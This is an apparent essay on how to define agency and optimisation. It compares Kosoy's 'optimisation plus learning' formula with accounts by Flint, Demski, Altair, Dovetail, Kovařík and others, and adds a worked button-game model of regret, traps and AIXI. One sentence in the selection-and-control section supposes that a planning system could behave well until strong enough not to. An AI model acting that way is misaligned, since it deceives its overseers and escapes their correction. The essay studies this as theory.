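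A system can also learn without feedback of Flint's kind. A robot could photograph a maze once from above, plan a route, and then follow the route with its sensors off. It would get out of any maze whose walls don't move, without knowing beforehand which maze it will face, so it is an agent by Kosoy's formula. But the results of its movements don't affect what it does next.

Flint could reply that the robot's search for a route is already a feedback loop inside a computer. A more practical reply is that a single slipping wheel would put the robot off course for good. A system that has to succeed in many worlds, some with slippery floors, will almost certainly need feedback. Feedback is therefore more a common way to achieve what Kosoy describes than a rival to it.

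### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski instead distinguished between selection, where an optimiser can try out its options, and control, where it gets only one run. Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search method. The program tries a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, gets a score for it, and tries another. A bad candidate does no harm beyond the time spent on it, because only the final choice matters. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It flies only once, and every turn affects both the outcome and which turns it can make later.

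The difference affects how we measure optimisation. With simulated annealing, we can compare the final choice with a candidate picked at random from the same list. With the missile, we have to compare the actual flight with flights that never happened, so we must decide what would count as an unguided flight.

Demski was responding to work on mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves optimise. That work defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by an explicitly represented objective. The definition excludes bottle caps, as intended, but it also excludes plants. It may exclude guided missiles too, because a missile can track its target with a simple model and still steer by a formula, without considering alternatives. Demski thought that controllers become agent-like at some point before they start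 to search.

Many powerful systems combine selection and control. A chess program controls the real game, in which it can't take back a move, by selecting among many simulated continuations. Demski thought the combination matters for safety, because a system that searches through plans might work out that it should behave well until it is strong enough not to. A system that, like a plant, doesn't search through plans could also do serious harm, but not by planning a deception.

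Kosoy's formula leaves out whether every attempt counts or only the final choice, which matters to the distinction between selection and control. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. The machines never change, so no pull affects the value of a later one. Demski still classes the problem as control, because the gambler keeps the result of every pull and has to weigh trying an uncertain machine against staying with the best one so far. If the casino offered a thousand free pulls and paid out only on a final choice, the problem would be one of selection.

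In both versions the gambler doesn't know the payouts at the start, and a good strategy works whatever they are. The formula "optimisation plus learning" therefore covers both, but learning is much harder when mistakes count. Traps, for example, exist only under control, because someone with unlimited free trials can make a fatal mistake and try again. Anyone using Kosoy's formula to say how capable an agent is should also specify whether its performance while learning counts.

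Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control exact and was satisfied with none. One was that a selector evaluates every option perfectly, but the methods that train neural networks work from noisy scores. Another was that selection happens offline, before anything is at stake, while control happens online. Evolution is a counterexample, because it selects even though each generation has to survive. The most radical suggestion was that selection and control are two ways of analysing the same system. For example, a clever search program selects among candidates, but it also has to control its use of computing time, because evaluating each candidate takes some.

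A later reviewer who had studied both numerical optimisation and control systems liked the distinction but doubted how much anyone could predict from it, because a robot built on one strategy can imitate a robot built on another. This is a reasonable doubt about inferring behaviour from internal design, but it doesn't affect the slot machine example, where the difference lies in the casino's rules rather than in how the gambler thinks.

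### Choosing between gambles

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) looks for a unit of optimisation as widely useful as the bit is for information. Yudkowsky's measure depends only on a ranking of outcomes. A system that achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes gets 2 bits, whether its result is almost as good as the best or barely better than the third. The post tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another, but each attempt has a flaw. For example, one version gives a system almost no credit if someone adds a terrible outcome to the list, even one that could never happen.

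In a comment below the post, Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, suggested that the distances matter only for agents. On this view, optimisation is a system's movement up a ranking of states. An agent also has a utility function, because it has to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. The comment can be attributed to Altair because it calls four drafts about optimisation "my" drafts, and LessWrong's page on *Optimization* lists all four under Altair's name.

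Altair's example has five states, ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent in C has two options. One gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. The other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't favour either option, because the second could lead to either the best state or the worst.

Suppose the states are evenly spaced, with values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average value of the first option is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4, and the average value of the second is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the options tie. Uneven spacing can break the tie without changing the ranking of the states. If E is worth 5, the second option's average rises to 3.0 and it is the better choice. If E is worth 3.5, the second option's average falls to 2.1 and the first option is better.

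Altair contrasted this with gradient descent, which the square-root program uses. Gradient descent finds the direction in which a number falls and moves that way. Natural selection doesn't compare gambles either, since mutations arise at random and some of the organisms that carry them die.

Another commenter objected that a system can act without deciding between the two options, by picking one at random. This is true, but a system that picks at random whenever its options are uncertain will not get far up any ranking. The same commenter made a stronger point about where utilities come from. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that someone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the average of some utility function. Their theorem doesn't show that an agent has to satisfy those conditions.

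People often violate them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, mention the Allais paradox as a difficulty for theories that represent every goal by numbers. In a standard version, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has zero value, the first choice implies that 11% of the value of a million is more than 10% of the value of five million, and the second implies the reverse. These people are obviously agents, so Altair's argument can establish at most that an agent needs some way of weighing gambles.

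Gradient descent is also a worse example than it seems, because the sizes of differences matter in it just as they do in the choice between gambles. When engineers train a neural network, a typical change to the weights lowers the error on some training examples and raises it on others. Gradient descent makes changes that lower the average error, which depends on how much each error rises or falls. If a change lowers the error by 3 on one training example and raises it by 1 on each of two others, the average falls even though most of the errors rise.

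Altair could reply that gradient descent still doesn't predict the results of several actions and choose among them. The original comment did mention that an agent can model the probable results of its actions. But then the modelling sets agents apart, and the numbers are secondary.

Mateusz Bagiński raised a related problem in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024). In a world with chance events, we can't always tell from a ranking of states which of two optimisers is better. Suppose one reaches the best state half the time and the third best otherwise, and a rival reaches the second-best state 60% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. We can't compare them without deciding how much better each state is than the next. Bagiński concludes that treating optimisation as movement up a ranking may be of little use in realistic settings. This is only a limited objection to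 Altair's proposal, because it shows that the person comparing the optimisers needs numerical values for the states, but not that the optimisers need them. Altair had also said that the work on rankings dealt only with deterministic systems.

Altair's proposal and Kosoy's formula give opposite results in two simple cases. A backgammon program that knows the rules and the odds of the dice constantly has to weigh gambles, but the next roll is the only thing about its world that it doesn't know. It has the mark of an agent on Altair's view, even though it doesn't need to learn anything. The maze explorer can search an unfamiliar maze passage by passage until it finds the exit, without using probabilities or numbers, and it is one of the clearest agents by Kosoy's formula. The two views agree in the more common case where a system has to gamble because it doesn't know which world it is in.

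### Parts instead of performance

Altair's research group, Dovetail, has since adopted a broader definition. On its page *Agent*, the group lists five requirements: a boundary between the system and its environment, channels for input and output, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism such as planning or search that uses the model and the values to choose actions. The group summarises this informally as "agents do things for reasons".

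Dovetail's argument for this list starts from almost the same idea that Kosoy's formula ends with. The group wants to describe a dangerous kind of system, one that strongly optimises the world and would do so in any of a wide variety of environments. Such a system needs outputs to affect its environment. It also needs inputs, because a sequence of actions that improves matters in one environment may make them worse in another. Since the system reliably improves matters anyway, it must use its observations to work out which environment it is in, and so it must have some kind of model of that environment.

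The argument depends on how varied the environments are, as Kosoy's formula does. In mazes where every wall connects to the boundary, a robot that keeps one hand on the wall gets out without a model. Even in more varied environments, the argument shows only that something inside the system has to vary with the world. The running total in a PID controller does that, and it is only a single number. The argument therefore doesn't show that the system has a world model that predicts the effects of different actions, let alone a planner and a separate representation of values. Dovetail uses the term "agent structure problem" for the question of whether successful behaviour guarantees this internal organisation.

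Because the definition concerns parts, something can fail completely and still be an agent. In *Unsuccessful agents*, Dovetail imagines putting a working program that maximises a utility function in a hopeless situation. The program might have no inputs or outputs, or it might have plenty of observations but none about the things it values. Its range of possible models might be too poor to fit its world, or an adversary might work out what it wants and bring about the opposite. Dovetail says that the program is still an agent in all these cases, and that a good formal definition should detect it.

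Kosoy's formula can accommodate most of this. It measures how well a policy would do across a class of worlds, so a capable planner in a world where it cannot succeed is still an agent relative to a class of easier worlds. A program with no inputs or outputs is harder to accommodate. If it has lost them permanently, it has no policy for the formula to assess. A program whose models are too crude to fit any world would also count as an agent if judged by its parts, but not if judged by its performance.

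A lookup table produces the reverse disagreement. Suppose a table lists the right move for every history of observations in a large and varied class of mazes. It would be far too big to build, but a robot that used it would escape from any of the mazes without knowing beforehand which one it was in. The robot is an agent by Kosoy's formula but not by Dovetail's definition, because it has no planner and no representation of what it values.

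The best argument for looking at a system's parts is that one that fails every test because it lacks access to the outside world may succeed as soon as somebody connects it. *Defining agents*, another of Dovetail's pages, adds that a method for finding an agent inside an AI system would probably also find its world model and its values. Researchers could then read those values, or point the agent's search at a different goal. This is a good reason to want a structural test, but Dovetail describes finding one as a research problem it has yet to solve.

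Flint's work on feedback suggests a reason for caution. Flint finds it remarkable that we can build agents with perception separate from planning, a division most engineers take for granted. A self-driving car could instead store all its sensor data and search through pairs, each combining a possible explanation of the data with a plan. This would be very inefficient, since a thousand explanations and a thousand plans make a million pairs, but the car would work without ever settling on a set of beliefs. A tree seems to have no internal search, yet it grows away from shade and redirects its roots when its water source moves.

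Dovetail allows for such cases to some extent. Its definition does not require sharp divisions between the parts, and a system counts as more of an agent the closer it comes to an ideal one. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, go further and replace the single scale with a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef, so it has some of these capacities at a low level. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room also has a low level overall, but a different mix of capacities.

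Chai and Railton define learning more narrowly than Kosoy does, as noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations. It is only one of their seven capacities, which seems to make it much less important than it is for Kosoy, but they argue that it is hard to separate from the other six, because anyone who acts on an expectation also tests it. They disagree with Kosoy mostly about whether a simple system that lacks this capacity, such as a light-seeking larva with fixed responses, should be called an agent.

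### What depends on the observer

Kosoy gave the verdicts on rocks, Q-learning and AlphaGo in reply to a 2019 essay by Vojtěch Kovařík. Kovařík starts from anthropomorphism, the habit of predicting things by treating them as people with odd goals or abilities. We can also use other kinds of model to predict things, for instance by treating a bacterium as a program that follows a chemical gradient. According to Kovařík, a thing shows agent-like behaviour to a particular person if a model that this person regards as an agent would predict that behaviour accurately.

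Kovařík measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecast gives to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If we treat a chess program as a player who wants to win and give it a 90% chance of beating an amateur, we score 0.01 if it wins. A forecaster with no idea who will win says 50% and scores 0.25, so treating the program as an agent gives a more accurate forecast in this example.

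Something can be both agent-like and not agent-like, because two very different models may both predict it well. The laws of physics predict how a rock rolls downhill, and in a simple case so does assuming that the rock wants to get lower. Kovařík thinks much of the confusion about agency comes from treating these descriptions as incompatible. What a thing is made of is a separate and more objective matter. A person wouldn't be a lookup table just because an enormous one could predict everything they do.

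Kovařík's and Kosoy's accounts differ on AlphaGo without its training loop. The easiest way to predict how its games will end is to assume that it is trying to win, so most people would find its behaviour agent-like, but Kosoy says it isn't an agent. Kovařík did not see this as a reason to reject Kosoy's concept, and replied that the essay described how people already use the word "agency", not which concepts researchers should study. Kovařík considered learning, as Kosoy described it, one of the promising candidates for study.

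Yudkowsky now describes optimisation in similar terms. In a May 2026 revision of LessWrong's *Optimization* page, he calls it a way of viewing a process that we adopt when assuming a target makes the outcome easier to predict. We can be confident that the chess program Stockfish will beat us even though we don't know its next move. Assuming that a ball on a rugged mountain has the bottom as its target gives the wrong prediction, because the ball gets stuck in the first deep pit, so it is better to predict its path step by step. Yudkowsky therefore regards Stockfish as more of an optimiser than the ball.

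If prediction is the test for both optimisation and agency, it alone can't show how they differ. It also faces a problem that commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised about Yudkowsky's measure. One complained that a person who knew everything about a system would never be surprised by its success, so nothing would count as an optimiser for that person. Altair answered that the measure depends on how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, whatever we know. Another commenter pointed out that working out how likely a result would be without anyone trying is most of the problem, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert.

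Abel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't dictate, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

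The choice is easiest to see in the boundary between agent and environment. When someone uses a stick to feel their way, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the environment. When a program uses a neural network to process what it observes, we can include the whole network in the agent or only the last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our description. If a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we can tell that the wall is not the source of its fall only because our description includes the ball. Goals also depend on a choice, because we can find a goal to fit any behaviour. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° has the goal of doing so.

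Kosoy counts AlphaGo as a sort of agent with its training loop but not without it, so the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. People who agree on the boundary should still agree on the answer, just as people who agree on a frame of reference agree on an object's speed. The question we are asking often settles which frame to use, so Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choice arbitrary. For example, to predict what AlphaGo will do after its engineers stop training it, we have to leave out the training loop.

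Frame dependence therefore supplements Kosoy's formula more than it conflicts with it. Applying the formula requires specifying where the system ends, as well as a class of worlds and a standard of success.

### Learning that ends and learning that doesn't

Abel and colleagues' *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that the field has mostly treated learning as a search for a solution. For example, a program plays many games of Go or backgammon until it plays well enough, and then it can stop learning. The field's standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, encourages this view. In this model, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and mathematicians have proved that every such process has at least one best policy that never needs to change. The paper recommends that researchers also study learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps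 improving and never reaches a final answer.

Kosoy's formula seems to fit the older picture. An agent starts out not knowing which world it is in, and once it finds out, it has nothing left to learn. When the maze explorer has mapped the whole maze, it might as well write down a table of moves and follow it, behaving exactly like the table robot. If agency means endless adaptation, an explorer that threw away its ability to explore would stop being an agent at that moment, although its success so far would be the same.

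One can answer this without changing the formula. A world includes everything that will happen in it, so a maze whose walls move next week is a different world from one whose walls stay put. If the class contains both, an explorer that stops looking will fail in the one that changes. Success across a class of worlds that keep changing therefore requires endless adaptation.

This answer works less well for worlds that are too complicated for the agent to represent. The agent may keep improving forever without finding the best policy, and it isn't obvious what standard to judge it by. The essay leaves open whether the usual measures of learning still apply there. Kosoy's work on learners whose hypotheses don't include the true environment is an attempt to deal with much the same difficulty.

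### Which accounts compete with the formula

The accounts given by Kovařík and by Abel and colleagues don't compete with the formula that an agent is an optimiser that learns, because they answer different questions. Kovařík asks when people find it useful to call something an agent, and Abel and colleagues ask what we have to specify before we can say whether something is one. Someone could accept both accounts and still think that Kosoy had picked out the most important property. Demski's distinction is also compatible with the formula, because a system can learn through trials that have no consequences or in a single run. It adds a question about what is lost during learning, which Kosoy's review doesn't raise.

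Flint's feedback account conflicts with the definition of an agent as an optimiser that learns, but only for simple devices such as the thermostat. In more varied worlds, feedback is mainly how agents find out where they are. Altair's proposal about gambles is a real alternative to the definition, but a weaker one, because people who violate the rules of utility theory are still agents and ordinary training methods already trade large gains against small losses.

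The strongest alternative to Kosoy's definition is the definition by parts, which requires an agent to have a world model and a planner. Unlike Kosoy's, it counts a planner that can never succeed as an agent and excludes a vast lookup table that always succeeds. Engineers are unlikely to build either on purpose, so the difference matters in practice only if systems of a realistic size can cope with many worlds without a world model and a planner.

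## A mathematical model: one known world and many possible worlds

Kosoy's formula is about how well a system performs, so we can illustrate it with a simple numerical example. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and a player presses one of them in each of ten rounds. In world L, the left button gives 1 point per press and the right button gives none. In world R, the right button gives 1 point and the left gives none. Nothing on the machine shows which world the player is in.

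### Optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, which is based on how improbable an equally good result would be by chance, comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). As a formula, it is

bits of optimisation = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good)

Every halving of the share adds one bit.

Pressing one of two buttons ten times gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. In world L, only one sequence, left ten times, earns all 10 points. A system built for L that always presses left therefore achieves 10 bits of optimisation there. In world R, the same presses earn nothing. The share of sequences that do at least as well is then 1, so the system achieves 0 bits.

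This calculation assumes that all sequences would be equally likely if nothing were optimising. Suppose instead that the right button is so stiff that someone fiddling idly would press the left one nine times out of ten. Ten left presses in a row would then happen by chance about 35% of the time, and would count as only 1.5 bits.

Readers of the essay also pointed out that the measure ignores how many attempts a system needed. It gives as much credit for climbing a single smooth hill as for finding the highest of many peaks, if both targets are equally small. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not the effort of hitting it. Another reader pointed out that a high score isn't always evidence of an optimiser. If any optimiser would have scored at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits suggests that there wasn't one, even though chance would produce a score that high only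 once in 1,024 tries.

The main limitation for Kosoy's purposes is that a score in one world gives no information about the score in another. Yudkowsky knew this, and told a commenter that he did not equate intelligence with some number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

### Regret across a class of worlds

A player could instead follow a slightly longer rule, pressing left until a press earns nothing and then using the other button from then on. In world L, this player presses left ten times and earns 10 points, the same score as the system built for L. In world R, the first press earns nothing and the other nine earn a point each, for a total of 9. Only 11 of the 1,024 sequences earn 9 points or more, so this result is worth about 6.5 bits.

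Regret is the usual measure of such differences. It is how much less a policy earns in a world than the best policy for that world would:

regret of *π* in *μ* = (most that any policy can earn in *μ*) − (what *π* earns in *μ*)

Here *π* is the policy and *μ* is the world. We compare *π* with a policy chosen by someone who already knows which world it is. For policies that involve chance, the table gives their average points in each world.

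| Policy | Points in L | Points in R | Regret in L | Regret in R | Mean of L and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Press left, switch if unpaid | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Choose the first button at random, switch if unpaid | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

A policy succeeds over a class of worlds if its regret is low in each of them. Whether a given regret is low depends on the length of the game. The player that switches loses at most 1 point in total, so its loss per round in world R is 0.1 over ten rounds and 0.001 over a thousand. The player that always presses left loses 1 point every round in R.

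In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy uses this idea to define learning. A system has learned a fact when its behaviour is the best possible given that fact. So it has learned which of several worlds is the true one when it ends up behaving as well as the best policy for that world. Statisticians call a guarantee of this kind, which holds for each world separately, frequentist.

The player that switches has learned in this sense, but it is itself a fixed two-line rule, much like Räz's improved hard-wired model.

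### One larger world

One can object that learning, defined this way, adds nothing to optimisation. Suppose a fair coin hidden inside the machine determines which button gives points. The coin is part of the machine, so there is now only one world, and it is fully known. No policy can average more than half a point on its first press or more than 1 point on each later press, so the highest possible average over ten presses is 9.5. Pressing left first, then switching if that gives no point, scores either 10 or 9, which averages 9.5. The learner is therefore an optimal policy for a single known world, and "optimisation plus learning" seems to reduce to optimisation.

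We can redescribe any class of worlds as a single world in the same way. We give each world a probability (the set of probabilities is called a prior) and treat the draw as an event inside one larger world. As Kosoy's agenda explains, the policy with the lowest average regret is then also the one with the highest average reward, because no policy can change the best possible score in each world. But that policy's regret drops to zero when we treat the class as a single world. In the button game, it drops from half a point to zero even though the player presses the same buttons.

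This gives some support for treating the explorer robot and all its possible mazes as one physical system. It suggests that not knowing which world one is in and not knowing some fact about one's world differ only in how the uncertainty is described.

The reply is that a policy can be the best on average and still do badly in one of the worlds. Suppose that one button is safe and always pays 0.9. Nobody has tried the other. There is a 1% chance that it pays 1 every time and a 99% chance that it never pays anything. Over ten rounds, a player who never tries it earns

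10 × 0.9 = 9

A player who tries it in the first round, and goes back to the safe button if it doesn't pay, earns on average

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (9 × 0.9) = 8.119

So the optimal policy is never to try it. Over *T* rounds, the average total is 0.9*T* without trying it and 0.901*T* − 0.891 with trying it. The two are equal at 891 rounds, so trying it is better only in a longer game.

If the untried button is the good one, a player following the optimal policy loses 0.1 points per round, or 80 points over 800 rounds, and never finds out. The loss can even continue forever in an endless game where each later round counts for slightly less. A player who in effect looks ahead fewer than 891 rounds will never try the button, because the calculation is the same in every round.

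Therefore an optimiser of the larger world doesn't have to learn which smaller world it is in, and sometimes the optimal choice is not to find out. Kosoy's formula is stricter, because an agent has to do well both in the world where the untried button is good and in the world where it isn't.

The objection is still partly right. If the untried button had a 50% chance of being good instead of 1%, trying it once would be the optimal policy, averaging 9.05 compared with 9 for never trying it. So the player who tries the button is also the optimiser of a larger world, though one with different odds. We can often redescribe an agent as an optimiser in this way, but we can't always redescribe an optimiser as an agent, because many optimisers of a larger world fail in some of the worlds it contains. An optimal policy may or may not learn, depending on the odds and the length of the game.

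The two standards converge under favourable conditions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention a class of worlds in which a player can always get back to where it was. If the player also looks further ahead as time goes on, the policy that is best on average approaches the best policy for whichever world it is in. For example, pressing the untried button does no lasting harm, so it is worth trying when the horizon is long enough.

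Kosoy gives two reasons for caring about performance in each world. One is that we live in only one universe, and a good average over many imagined universes is no reason to expect success in the real one. The other is that evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, but they turned out to be fairly good at writing code and designing rockets, which hints at a general guarantee of performance.

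In the exchange about how to define intelligence, the other participant offered a simpler explanation, that evolution may have given animals expectations that happen to suit our world, so doing well on average according to those expectations is enough. This seems plausible, since the same physics governs berries and rockets. But an animal whose expectations suit every situation governed by our physics already does well across a large class of worlds. The disagreement is then mostly about how wide that class is, rather than whether agency involves one.

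### Traps and passwords

In a variant of the original game, a wrong first press ends it. A player who presses left first earns 10 in world L and 0 in world R, and one who presses right first earns the reverse. A player who presses left first with probability *p* averages 10*p* in L and 10(1 − *p*) in R. These averages always add up to 10, so no policy can average more than 5 in both worlds, and a longer game only increases the regret.

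This is a trap. The agenda gives an almost identical example, where one action leads to a reward of +1 forever and the other to −1 forever. No method can learn a class that contains both versions of such a world, because the player finds out which world it is in only after making a choice it cannot undo.

If we put the hidden coin back inside the machine, the trap disappears. There is then only one world, and every policy that keeps pressing the paying button averages 5. No policy can do better, so these policies have zero regret. Kosoy noticed in the earlier exchange that whether something is a trap depends on which uncertainty we count as the player's ignorance and which as chance within the world.

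In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe another game. Someone lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has noticed the pattern and says "yes", and the questioner then shoots them. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing what is most likely to work given what one knows, even if it sometimes fails. This is a reasonable way to judge the player, but it means accepting success on average across possible worlds instead of success in each one, which Kosoy resists.

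Worlds without traps can still be too hard. Suppose the machine starts paying only after the player enters a password of ten digits, each 0 or 1. A wrong password does no harm, and the player can start again. A player who knows the password needs ten presses, but there are 1,024 possible passwords, so a player who doesn't know it will need about 512 tries on average, or about 5,000 presses.

No general rule can guarantee that regret stays modest whenever a world is simple to describe and easy to get around. Kosoy's agenda shows this with an example like the password machine. The machine's description is short, since its only unusual feature is a ten-digit password, and a player who knows the password can get from any position to any other in a few presses. But every extra digit doubles the search, and a twenty-digit password takes more than 500,000 tries to find.

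Kosoy proposes that we stop counting the password as something the player ought to learn, because no method can do better than guessing. We would instead compare the player with someone who knows how the machine works but not the password. This treats the password as a chance event within the world, as the objection did with the coin. Treating an unknown as chance is therefore sometimes legitimate, and a theory of agency needs a principle for when to do it. Kosoy suggests borrowing one from the mathematics of data compression, which has ways of separating the structured part of a description from the random part.

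Both examples show why any claim of success "in any world" has to leave some worlds out. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that if two policies ever behave differently, some computable world gives full reward forever after the first one's choice at that point and none after the other's. So no policy can match another in every computable world and beat it in some, even if the other does nothing at all, which means we can't use this test to rank policies over all computable worlds.

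Nobody has found the right restriction. In the exchange about intelligence, Kosoy suggested limiting the class to worlds that a series of learners can explore layer by layer. Each learner would inherit enough knowledge from the previous one to avoid the traps in the next layer. Evolution, humanity and the individual human would form such a series. The other participant objected that people can't handle nuclear war by trial and error. Kosoy answered that they don't need to, because existing knowledge already shows that it would be a disaster. The task, in Kosoy's view, is to describe the kind of world that reliably provides such warnings. The other participant thought features of physics were a more promising starting point, such as the tendency of most effects to stay local and die away. The two proposals could probably be combined, but neither is yet an exact definition.

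### Every computable world at once

Legg and Hutter keep all the worlds and give them different weights. Their measure of the intelligence of a policy *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every computable world *μ* whose rewards never total more than 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the average total reward the policy earns in that world. *K*(*μ*) is the world's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves a world's weight in the sum, so a world with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with an 11-bit program has a weight of 1/2,048.

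To apply this to the buttons, suppose each rewarded press earns 0.1, so a perfect game earns 1. Suppose also that world L takes 5 bits to describe and world R takes 6. Always pressing left earns 1 in L and 0 in R, which contributes 1/32, or about 0.031, to the total. The player that switches earns 1 in L and 0.9 in R, which contributes 1/32 + 0.9/64, or about 0.045.

The formula gives higher scores for the versatility that Kosoy associates with agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complex world and badly nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that scores higher. This learner records which rewards followed which actions, takes the best known action 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. It would soon find the button that gives the reward, although its random presses would still make it miss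 the reward in about one round in twenty.

More capable learners score higher still. In one of Legg and Hutter's worlds, a player earns reward only by alternating between two actions, so it needs to remember its last action. In another, the player is a child at a slide, who can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting twice, but a player that looks only one step ahead never climbs.

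Hutter's AIXI is the policy with the highest possible score. At each step it considers every computable world that fits its history so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then works out how each possible course of action would go in those worlds and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every world. It serves as an ideal of an agent that uses a single rule in any world it might meet.

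The reduction objection also applies to AIXI, on the largest possible scale. A lottery over all computable worlds replaces the coin that chooses between two, and Leike and Hutter treat the whole lottery as a single world and define AIXI as the optimal policy for it. AIXI therefore has the same weakness as the agent in the untried button example. Its predictions about the reward from its own behaviour become accurate in the long run, but its predictions about actions it never takes may remain inaccurate.

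Legg and Hutter justify the weights by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. The sequence shows that people expect simple patterns, and this expectation has served them well. It is less clear whether the definition of intelligence should include it, since a system could be excellent in our own complicated world and mediocre in most of the simple ones.

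### The choice of language and of reward

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In theoretical work, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For many purposes the choice of language hardly matters, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. Switching languages therefore changes the complexity of anything by at most a constant.

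Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such protection. They pick any computable policy, such as always pressing the safe button. Then they construct a language in which a very short program describes a world that looks normal while the player follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever once the player departs from it. They call the resulting prior dogmatic because the expected punishment keeps AIXI following an arbitrary policy.

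The language can be set up so that AIXI starts out about 99% sure that it is in this world. Evidence never reduces its confidence, because the punishing world looks exactly like the normal ones as long as AIXI obeys the policy. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the expected reward for departing from the policy is at most 0.01, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. If it has to choose between several buttons, it may stick forever with any button that gives some reward. If it has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, a dogmatic prior can hold it to a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing.

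Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that AIXI converges to the best possible performance wherever a general agent can, and they listed bandit problems among the examples. The later result shows that whether AIXI does so for bandits depends on the language.

The measure of intelligence also depends on the choice of language. One language can give nearly all the weight to a world where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. AIXI scores close to zero when measured in that language. In another language, the policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

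These languages are obviously contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a language natural. The language that makes AIXI 99% sure of punishment lengthens any ordinary program by at most 7 bits, so by that measure it isn't far from a normal one. We could require short translations to and from some standard language, but we would still have to choose the standard, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out.

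Exploring more than AIXI does helps to some extent. Leike and Hutter describe a policy by Tor Lattimore that does this, and its average shortfall tends to zero in every computable world, whatever the language. But the shortfall is relative to the best that anyone could do from the policy's current position, so a policy can meet this standard by entering a trap, where no better behaviour is possible. Lattimore's policy also has to take actions whose expected results are extremely bad or dangerous.

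A second complaint, in Kosoy's agenda, is that Legg and Hutter's measure builds in a choice of goal, which is always to collect a reward that arrives with the system's observations. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately, as the simplest way to tell a system what counts as success, but many goals depend on things the system may never observe. Someone may care about how many people have malaria, including people they will never see or hear about.

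A player could find the button that gives no reward and then press it in every round. It would have to discover which world it is in, just as the reward-seeking player does, and it would achieve its aim equally well, but it would score near the bottom. Leike and Hutter observe that getting a very low score is as hard as getting a very high one, because reversing the rewards turns one task into the other. A player with a low score may therefore be very good at pursuing a different goal.

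### Kosoy's measure of agency

Kosoy's proposed repair starts with the policy and looks for a goal and a prior that would make sense of it. The danger, as with the broken thermostat, is that a fitting goal and prior always exist, because any policy perfectly achieves the goal of behaving exactly as it does. Armstrong and Mindermann have argued on similar grounds that we can't infer what a system wants from its behaviour alone.

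The repair is to charge for the description of the goal. Kosoy calls the result the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure:

*g*(*π*) = highest value, over all *U* and *M*, of [ lowest *K*(*π*′) − *K*(*U*, *M*) ]

*U* is a candidate goal, written as a utility function. *M* is a candidate language, which determines how much weight the system gives to each possible world. *K*(*U*, *M*) is the number of bits needed to describe *U* and *M* together. The policies *π*′ are those whose average utility under *U*, with the worlds weighted by *M*, is at least as high as that of *π*. The formula picks out the one with the shortest program.

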